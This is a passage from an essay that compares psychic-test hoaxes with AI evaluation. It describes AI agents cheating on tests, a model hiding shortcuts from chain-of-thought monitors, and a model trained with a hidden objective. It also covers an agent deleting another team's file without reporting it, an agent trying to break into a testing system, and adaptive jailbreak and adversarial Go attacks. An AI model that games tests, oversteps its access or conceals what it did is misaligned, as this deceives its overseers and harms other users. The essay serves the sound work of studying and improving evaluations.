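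A great advantage of Collins's scheme is that a magician's attack on a protocol gives a clear result. If he bends the spoon, the protocol is inadequate, and nobody has to argue about whether he could have done it. Any number of magicians can try before the claimant arrives and anyone becomes attached to him. The Edinburgh cube also suggests that a magician can be very useful from a distance, at least when the test depends on a sealed object.

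But magicians can look for flaws only in the protocol that the experimenters show them. The St. Louis rules for the envelope tests might have looked sound to a magician reviewing them, because they required an inspection afterwards, but the researchers gave up the inspection when Edwards asked to feel his envelope again. Gardner's position is supported by Diaconis, who found that published reports rarely reveal such lapses and that they usually come to light because a skilled observer was there.

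A magician observing a test also needs some authority. Diaconis went to Denver with a team of magicians to watch Ted Serios, who seemed to put mental images on Polaroid film. Several news crews had brought their own film, and Diaconis secretly switched about 20 boxes for marked film to see whether anyone had exposed the crews' film in advance. Nobody had, so he had guessed wrong about the method, but he had learned that anyone with quick hands could tamper with the film. Serios also held a small paper tube to his forehead, and sometimes in front of the lens, to focus his thoughts. When Diaconis thought he saw Serios slip something into the tube and asked to look, several scientists jumped up and shouted that Diaconis couldn't do that. Serios put the tube in his pocket, and nobody searched him.

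On balance, researchers should first ask magicians to attack a protocol, as Collins proposed, and then have someone present who can stop the test if anyone departs from it. Any careful assistant could do this for a test with a sealed cube, but a magician should do it for a live performer who chats, fidgets and asks for favours, because a layman will not know which favours could enable a trick.

Richard Wiseman and Robert Morris set out a more general procedure in *Guidelines for Testing Psychic Claimants* (1995). They advise researchers to think of as many ordinary explanations for the claimed ability as they can, take precautions against them, and report the test in enough detail for readers to judge whether the precautions worked. A physicist is most likely to need a magician's help with the first step, though he can sometimes look a trick up. Krippner recalls that at dinner during the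 1983 convention Randi did a card trick that visibly shook John Beloff. Krippner went home, consulted his books on sleight of hand and a colleague who performed magic, and sent Randi his solution. Randi told him he had almost worked it out.

### Magicians who were convinced

Randi complained in the Skeptical Inquirer about researchers who consult someone who only does card tricks for the family, and wanted them to use an experienced conjuror instead. But experience is no guarantee, since Eglinton convinced Kellar, who was an experienced conjuror.

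Hansen collected many such endorsements in a 1992 essay for the *Journal of the American Society for Psychical Research*. The Daily Grail, a website sympathetic to the paranormal, cites his work against Wiseman's remark that a glance at history would confirm magicians' scepticism. *George P. Hansen*, an openly hostile wiki article, disputes that two of the people, Prince and Dingwall, belong on the list. The remaining cases are still a problem for anyone who treats a magician's approval as proof. Charles Crussard, a French metallurgist who believed in Girard, could cite seven magicians who had found no sign of faking. Crussard also thought that Girard and Geller sometimes cheated to avoid disappointing an audience.

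Seven magicians who see nothing wrong may not know the method, or may have watched on a day when the performer took no risks. They also share much of their training, so their opinions are weaker evidence than seven independent ones. A magician's statement that he cannot explain an effect is therefore weak evidence that it is genuine. But when a magician beats the protocol, the experimenters can ask him how he did it and change the protocol to prevent it.

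## What the cases imply for people who test AI systems

Most measurements assume that the object won't react to being measured. Phillips could assume this about a spoon, but not about Shaw and Edwards, who watched the laboratory's tapes and changed their tricks to suit the camera. People who test what AI systems can do and how they behave have the same difficulty whenever a system changes its behavior because it is being tested.

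A system does not have to be clever to behave differently when it is tested. Gal (2024) recounts in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* how Volkswagen's cars switched to a low-pollution mode during laboratory tests but emitted nitrogen oxides at about 40 times the US limit on the road. The regulators measured the exhaust accurately in the laboratory but learned little about what the cars emitted in use.

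Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to cheat, but similar behaviour can appear without anyone intending it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot hand that researchers trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to look as if it were grasping the object, which satisfied the people judging it. Other researchers bred digital organisms and tried to prevent fast replication by checking the rate during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast except in those episodes, because the ones that happened to replicate slowly during the checks survived.

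The comparison with psychic claimants therefore holds whenever a programmer, a training process or the system's own planning adapts the system's behaviour to the test, but it is a much less reliable guide to motives.

### What a clean record is worth

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do, to work out how much a test can reveal about a system that adapts to it. In their example, a company gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 test tasks and releases it only if the company never catches it writing insecure code. Customers then use it for 10,000 tasks. The company initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant tries to write secure code, while a misaligned one prefers to slip in vulnerabilities once customers are using it.

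The value of 1,000 clean results depends on what a misaligned assistant can tell about its situation.

| What a misaligned assistant can tell | What it does | Chance that an assistant with a clean record is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it does not adapt to tests | Writes insecure code at random in 1% of tasks | Less than 1 in 20,000 |
| Whether each task is a test | Behaves well in tests and badly afterwards | 50%, as before |
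| That there are tests, but not which tasks they are | Writes insecure code in about one task in 1,000 | About 27% |
| Sometimes, that it is certainly in real use | May wait for an unmistakable sign before misbehaving | 50%, if it waits |

In the third case the assistant has to choose a single rate of misbehaviour, p, for tests and real use alike. It passes all the tests with probability (1 − p)^1,000. If it is indifferent between doing honest work and never being released, its gain after release is proportional to p. Its expected gain is then proportional to (1 − p)^1,000 × p, which is largest when p is 1/1,001. At that rate the assistant has a 37% chance of passing, so the company catches it nearly two times in three. If it passes, it introduces about ten vulnerabilities in the 10,000 tasks. An aligned assistant always passes, so the chance that an assistant with a clean record is misaligned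 is 0.37 ÷ 1.37, or 27%.

If the company doubled the number of tests, the assistant's best rate would fall by half. It would still pass about 37% of the time, but would then do half as much damage.

Most of the children who bent spoons at Bath cheated once they thought nobody was watching, much like the assistant in the last row. Collins and Pamplin would have learned nothing new from extra sessions with a watchful supervisor, which would only have made the children look more honest.

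The table also depends on the company recognising insecure code. If it misses some vulnerabilities, a misaligned assistant can insert only those and pass every test. Phillips had this problem with the keys.

These are toy models, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against trusting results that hold only in such models. A real company would have no good basis for the initial 50% estimate, and an aligned assistant would sometimes write insecure code by mistake, so one failure would not prove that an assistant was misaligned. But it is hard to see how a more realistic model could justify treating a clean record as evidence of alignment when the system can tell that it is being tested.

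### How often AI agents cheat

Evaluators have much better evidence of cheating by AI systems than historians have of most séance tricks, because the systems usually leave detailed records of what they did. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or deleting files. The test covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

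In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so the uncertainty is large. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The exact order of the best models is doubtful, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the top and the bottom of the list. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks may be its customers.

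The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the task's rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked tried to cheat at least sometimes. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which suggests that the rate of cheating depends heavily on how developers train their models.

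One of these tests was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system, which set off a security alert. Shaw and Edwards got into the St. Louis laboratory more easily, through an open window. An evaluator could set an impossible task on purpose as a control, because any success would have to come from cheating or a faulty scorer.

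How much cheating evaluators find also depends on how hard they look. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts at cybersecurity tasks by 22 models. When the models had no instruction about cheating, they cheated in 37.1% of their apparent successes. In earlier audits, NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in 0.3% of its records from one set of such tasks, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. These figures are not directly comparable, because the studies covered different models and NIST's figure is a share of all records, not only successes. NIST also acknowledged that its method might miss cases. Even so, an evaluator who had read only the earlier audits would probably have trusted the scores too much.

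Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. The sternest version of the instruction, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. This precaution is easy and useful, but the models still cheated too often for anyone to accept the remaining scores without checking them.

Asking the models afterwards works even less well. AISI found that they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Randi's rule that his magicians should confess if asked had much the same weakness, because it relied on their honesty.

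Some of the models may have misunderstood the rules, and AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive anyone. The online study *why do models task game* tried to separate possible motives. It found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on what the model believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. A fixed habit of taking shortcuts would not vary with these beliefs, so the result is good evidence that this model adapted to its circumstances. It does not show that the model wanted to mislead the grader, or that the other models in these tests worked the same way.

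### Training against written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, and evaluators read it for signs of cheating. Phillips had no such record of Edwards's thinking. But AISI found that models often took a shortcut without writing anything about it. In other cases, a model considered in writing whether an action would be cheating, then did it anyway.

A developer who finds such a passage may be tempted to penalise it in training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows how this can go wrong. Google examined a small training run, not used for any released model, in which the written reasoning had been exposed to this kind of pressure. Words associated with cheating became 61% rarer, but features of the solutions that usually indicate cheating became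 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run without the pressure, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions. The comparison is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the 26% increase, which might have happened anyway.

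The tapes in St. Louis had a similar effect, though the magicians studied them deliberately. The model didn't need to work anything out, because training favoured whatever avoided the penalty, including leaving out the incriminating words.

Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. A critical online post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, describes an error that exposed about 8% of a model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT) to the training reward. The error affected three Anthropic models and went unnoticed for a long time. The post credits Anthropic for disclosing it.

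### A planted objective

The closest parallel to Project Alpha in AI research is an exercise described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025). Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams that did not know the objective tried to identify it.

Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second system that scores its answers. The researchers gave their model documents describing invented flaws in such scoring systems, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited other flaws from the documents, although the training had never rewarded it for doing so. This suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing the scorer rather than a collection of odd habits. It did not disclose this aim when asked directly.

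Three of the teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective. That team was in much the same position as Phillips, who knew Shaw and Edwards only from what they did and said in front of him. After the hoax, he planned to check the backgrounds of future subjects, which is roughly the closest a psychical researcher can come to searching a model's training data.

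The result favours giving auditors more access, but with only one unsuccessful team, it is unclear how much of the difference was due to access and how much to skill or luck. The planted objective may also have been unusually easy to trace, because the training data included documents describing the flaws. Such documents would not exist if a model acquired an objective by accident. Researchers have since run related exercises on models that deliberately underperform, as in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025).

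The Anthropic exercise does well by the standards that Truzzi applied to Randi. The teams had agreed to take part, so nobody was in Schwarz's position. The organisers knew the right answer before the teams started looking, which made it hard to redefine success afterwards. They also published how they had trained the model and reported the failure along with the three successes.

Other AI researchers have gone further in fixing their criteria beforehand. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) preregistered 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, putting the plan on record before the results came in. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated with no teammate's work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Randi could have filed a similar plan for Project Beta,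 so that Truzzi would not have had to guess what the project was.

However, because the four teams had consented to the test, they knew they were looking for something, whereas Phillips had only a rumour and Randi's warnings, and an evaluator checking an ordinary model may have even less. Three successes out of four therefore probably overstate how often auditors would find a hidden objective in routine work. Organisers could make the exercise more realistic by mixing in models with nothing planted, and counting it as an error if a team reported a hidden objective in one of them. A company could also agree in general terms to be given planted models, as a parapsychology laboratory might have agreed to be sent fake subjects.

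Randi chose the subjects, advised their victim and judged the result. Gal recommends dividing such work, so that the person who designs a safety test is not the one who attacks the system. The designer tries to close loopholes and the attacker tries to use them, and someone doing both jobs may do one less thoroughly. Gal had seen the value of outside attackers in a public competition for AI tools that find brain tumours in scans. Entrants had an incentive to raise their scores without building safer tools, and the organisers kept revising the scoring to stop them. The competition exposed loopholes in much the same way as magicians asked to attack a protocol before the claimant arrives, but more slowly.

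### Reruns, copies and records

An AI evaluator can start each run with a fresh copy of the model that retains nothing from earlier runs. Phillips could not do this, because Shaw and Edwards learned from their sessions. The evaluator can also give identical copies the same task and change a single detail, such as the information they receive about who will check the work. Nobody could have repeated a test on Edwards and been sure that only one thing had changed.

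If the scorer has a loophole, a thousand runs may show only that the model can exploit it, just as a psychic claimant can keep passing the same faulty test. Models can also learn about tests without remembering them, because developers train new models on internet text, which may include the questions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. It is a better reason than Randi had for keeping his methods secret, but in both cases outsiders can't check all the details.

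Evaluators also have the advantage of fuller records. They can usually save every command an agent ran, whereas the cameras in St. Louis captured only what they were pointed at. NIST found its cases by reviewing records it had collected for other purposes. AISI staff read the records by hand before publishing a result, and the institute says that "to the best of our knowledge" no model has cheated successfully in its published results.

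Evaluators can also look inside a model to some extent, as three of the four auditing teams did. Kovařík and colleagues think this may be harder to fool than an ordinary test of behaviour. They add that a model might still adapt if it had information about the inspection, or if training favoured models that passed.

Finally, an evaluator may never learn why a model cheated. Once Edwards explained the trick with the keys, nobody doubted that he had meant to deceive Phillips, but a model that looks up an answer online may have misread the rules. The reason makes little difference to the validity of the test, since a model without internet access can't look up the answer in either case. It matters more to the decision whether to release the model. Clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding, but they would not be enough for a model that behaves well only when it expects someone to check.

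## Capable AI models beaten by narrow, unfamiliar attacks

People can also fool AI models, which puts the model in Phillips's place instead of Edwards's. The best example comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program won 97.3% of 1,000 games, although KataGo was playing well above the level of the best human players.

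The attacking program was a poor player. It lost to one of the researchers, a novice, and had a beginner's ranking after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. Yet it beats KataGo, which would easily beat the same novice.

### A ring of stones

KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead. Go programmers measure the search in "visits", and more visits make the program stronger. KataGo used 4,096 visits per move in the 1,000 games.

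KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could check what KataGo's network would do in any position, but it could not see the network's weights. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

An earlier attacker used a simpler trick, getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games. They then trained the second attacker against the repaired version, and it found a more serious weakness.

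In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker first places a small group where it looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside and then captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. An expert who analysed one of these games thought that even a person who had played for a few months might have saved the stones.

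More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but it still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits to find the saving move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

### Why KataGo misjudged the ring

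David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. In each layer of KataGo's network, information about a point can travel only to neighbouring points. The network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. For example, if a total of three arrives from the east and the stone touches one more empty point, a total of four goes on to the west. This works when the group is a line or has branches, but in a ring the totals can keep circulating and count the same liberties two or three times, so the group looks much safer than it is.

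Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. He had found that editing the position to break the ring removes the mistake, even if the other important features stay the same. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games, so a network that miscounts them rarely loses because of it.

KataGo's training had a gap like the one Randi saw in scientists' training. It always played against a copy of itself, and nothing in particular led that copy to build rings. KataGo therefore lacked practice with a kind of position that is common only when someone creates it on purpose. Unlike a physicist at a séance, though, KataGo was working within its field, since it only plays Go.

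The attacker also hid nothing from KataGo, which had every stone in its input and still evaluated the position wrongly. The radiologists who missed a gorilla, by contrast, were concentrating on something else. A closer human parallel is the hollow half-ball that looks like a whole ball from the front, however long a person stares at it.

### A person learns to do it

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

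Other people have since used the trick against several more programs. The researchers' attacking program, which loses to novices, won less often against programs it had not trained against, but it still beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%.

Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Much the same distinction applies to a good physicist testing a psychic, because a magician can arrange the worst case.

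### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker could not win any of 50 games against a new version using only 32 visits. The researchers then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continuing training on rings. For the second, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program using a vision transformer, a network in which distant points can exchange information directly. If Wu's explanation depended on information passing only between neighbours, this program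 should have been immune.

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on rings, December 2023 version | 512 | 91%, with a new trick |
| Training on rings, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on rings, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42%, by a different attacker |
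| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The new trick made KataGo give away two stones needlessly. All the other attacks in the table used rings. The transformer's defeat weakens the part of Wu's explanation about neighbouring points, though the rarity of rings in training could still be the main cause.

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But it had needed less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program it attacked.

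Tseng and colleagues found it easy to train a Go program to resist any one fixed attack. But the next attacker uses a slightly different ring of stones. People find the new ring no harder to defend against, while the program has to be trained again. The Creery sisters gave their investigators a similar problem when they switched from signalling with glances to signalling with coughs.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues tried a network that mixes the older design with transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attack, their estimate of the attack's chance of success fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. This is a promising improvement in recognising rings, but it comes from existing games and fairly small networks trained on human play, so it does not show what would happen if someone trained an attacker against the new design.

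KataGo has continued to improve. The update log on its training site lists a strong new network in March 2026 and a very strong, larger one in April. KataGo has also adopted transformers, and AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights" in its announcement *Transformers are here*. Neither the log nor the announcement describes a test against ring attacks, so the 2024 experiments are still the best guide. They give little reason to assume that a stronger network, or one with transformers, is safe.

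### Language models and attacks that adapt

Language models have comparable weaknesses. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or other material that the model reads while working for another person. Developers have published many defences against both, often with impressive test results.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 12 of these defences. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. More than 500 people also competed to beat the defences, and they found successful attacks in every scenario, including 265 against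 one defence and 178 against another.

The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to confirm that they had not just fooled the scoring system. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some cases, full access to the model. The results therefore show that the defences can fail, but not how hard they would be for an ordinary attacker to break. They also show that the earlier figures meant little, because the developers had mostly tested with known attacks or general-purpose ones that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Shaw and Edwards would likewise have looked harmless if they had kept repeating a trick that the St. Louis cameras could see.

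### Illusions that are not illusions

There is little evidence on how AI models respond to conjuring tricks, but researchers have tested them on visual illusions. In a typical example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A model may answer "equal" because it compared the lines, or because it recognised a famous picture and remembered the answer.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) introduced a test that can separate these possibilities. It alters pictures of 27 classic illusions, in some cases removing whatever causes the illusion. According to the summary in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026), the main finding is that models tend to stick to their original answer when someone changes the picture so that the sizes really do differ. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish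 between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on both genuine and fake illusions and reached a similar but more tentative conclusion.

These models make mistakes partly because they have learned about illusions. A person who knows one way of doing a trick can make the same kind of mistake, as Henry Sidgwick did when he thought he had worked out how Davey opened the locked slate. But a picture does not respond to the viewer, so these tests are weak evidence of how a model would handle a live magician who watches for the right moment.

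### How far the comparison with scientists goes

Phillips and KataGo were both very good at most of what they did, but each had a specific weakness that a much less accomplished opponent could exploit. Such weaknesses are much easier to find in a model. Shaw and Edwards risked exposure every time they tried something new on Phillips, and what they learned about him might not have worked on another physicist. Wang and colleagues could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and it wouldn't change in response to their attacks. Whatever they found would work on every copy of that network, and the ring trick also worked on programs that other teams had trained separately.

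A developer can use the same methods to train attackers against a model before release, retrain the model on the attacks they find, and give every user the improved version. No one could similarly prepare every physicist who might one day test a psychic.

However, a person can often learn more from a single explanation. Once Randi told the Edinburgh researchers that someone had taken their cube apart, they could see how it had been done. A novice Go player can learn to defend a ring after a short explanation, while KataGo remained vulnerable after training on a great many examples.

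More capable Go programs still have these weaknesses. Extra search reduces them, but soon takes an impractical amount of computation. A stronger network may be more vulnerable to a particular trick than a weaker one. The ring attacker that beat KataGo's best version did poorly against a much earlier and weaker version. After studying an earlier form of the attack, the researchers' Go expert suspected that the weak version survived because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do. Another attacker had found different weaknesses in that version, though.

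It is less clear whether more capable language models are harder to exploit. Nasr and colleagues compared attacks on defences but did not compare weaker models with stronger ones. Adam Gleave, one of the Go researchers, argued in Scientific American that if nobody can fix the problem in a game as simple as Go, jailbreaks in chatbots are unlikely to be fixed soon. Language models may have one advantage because a developer can warn them in words, as a teacher warns a novice about rings. But three of the 12 defences changed the wording or arrangement of a model's instructions, and adapted attacks beat each of the three at least 95% of the time.
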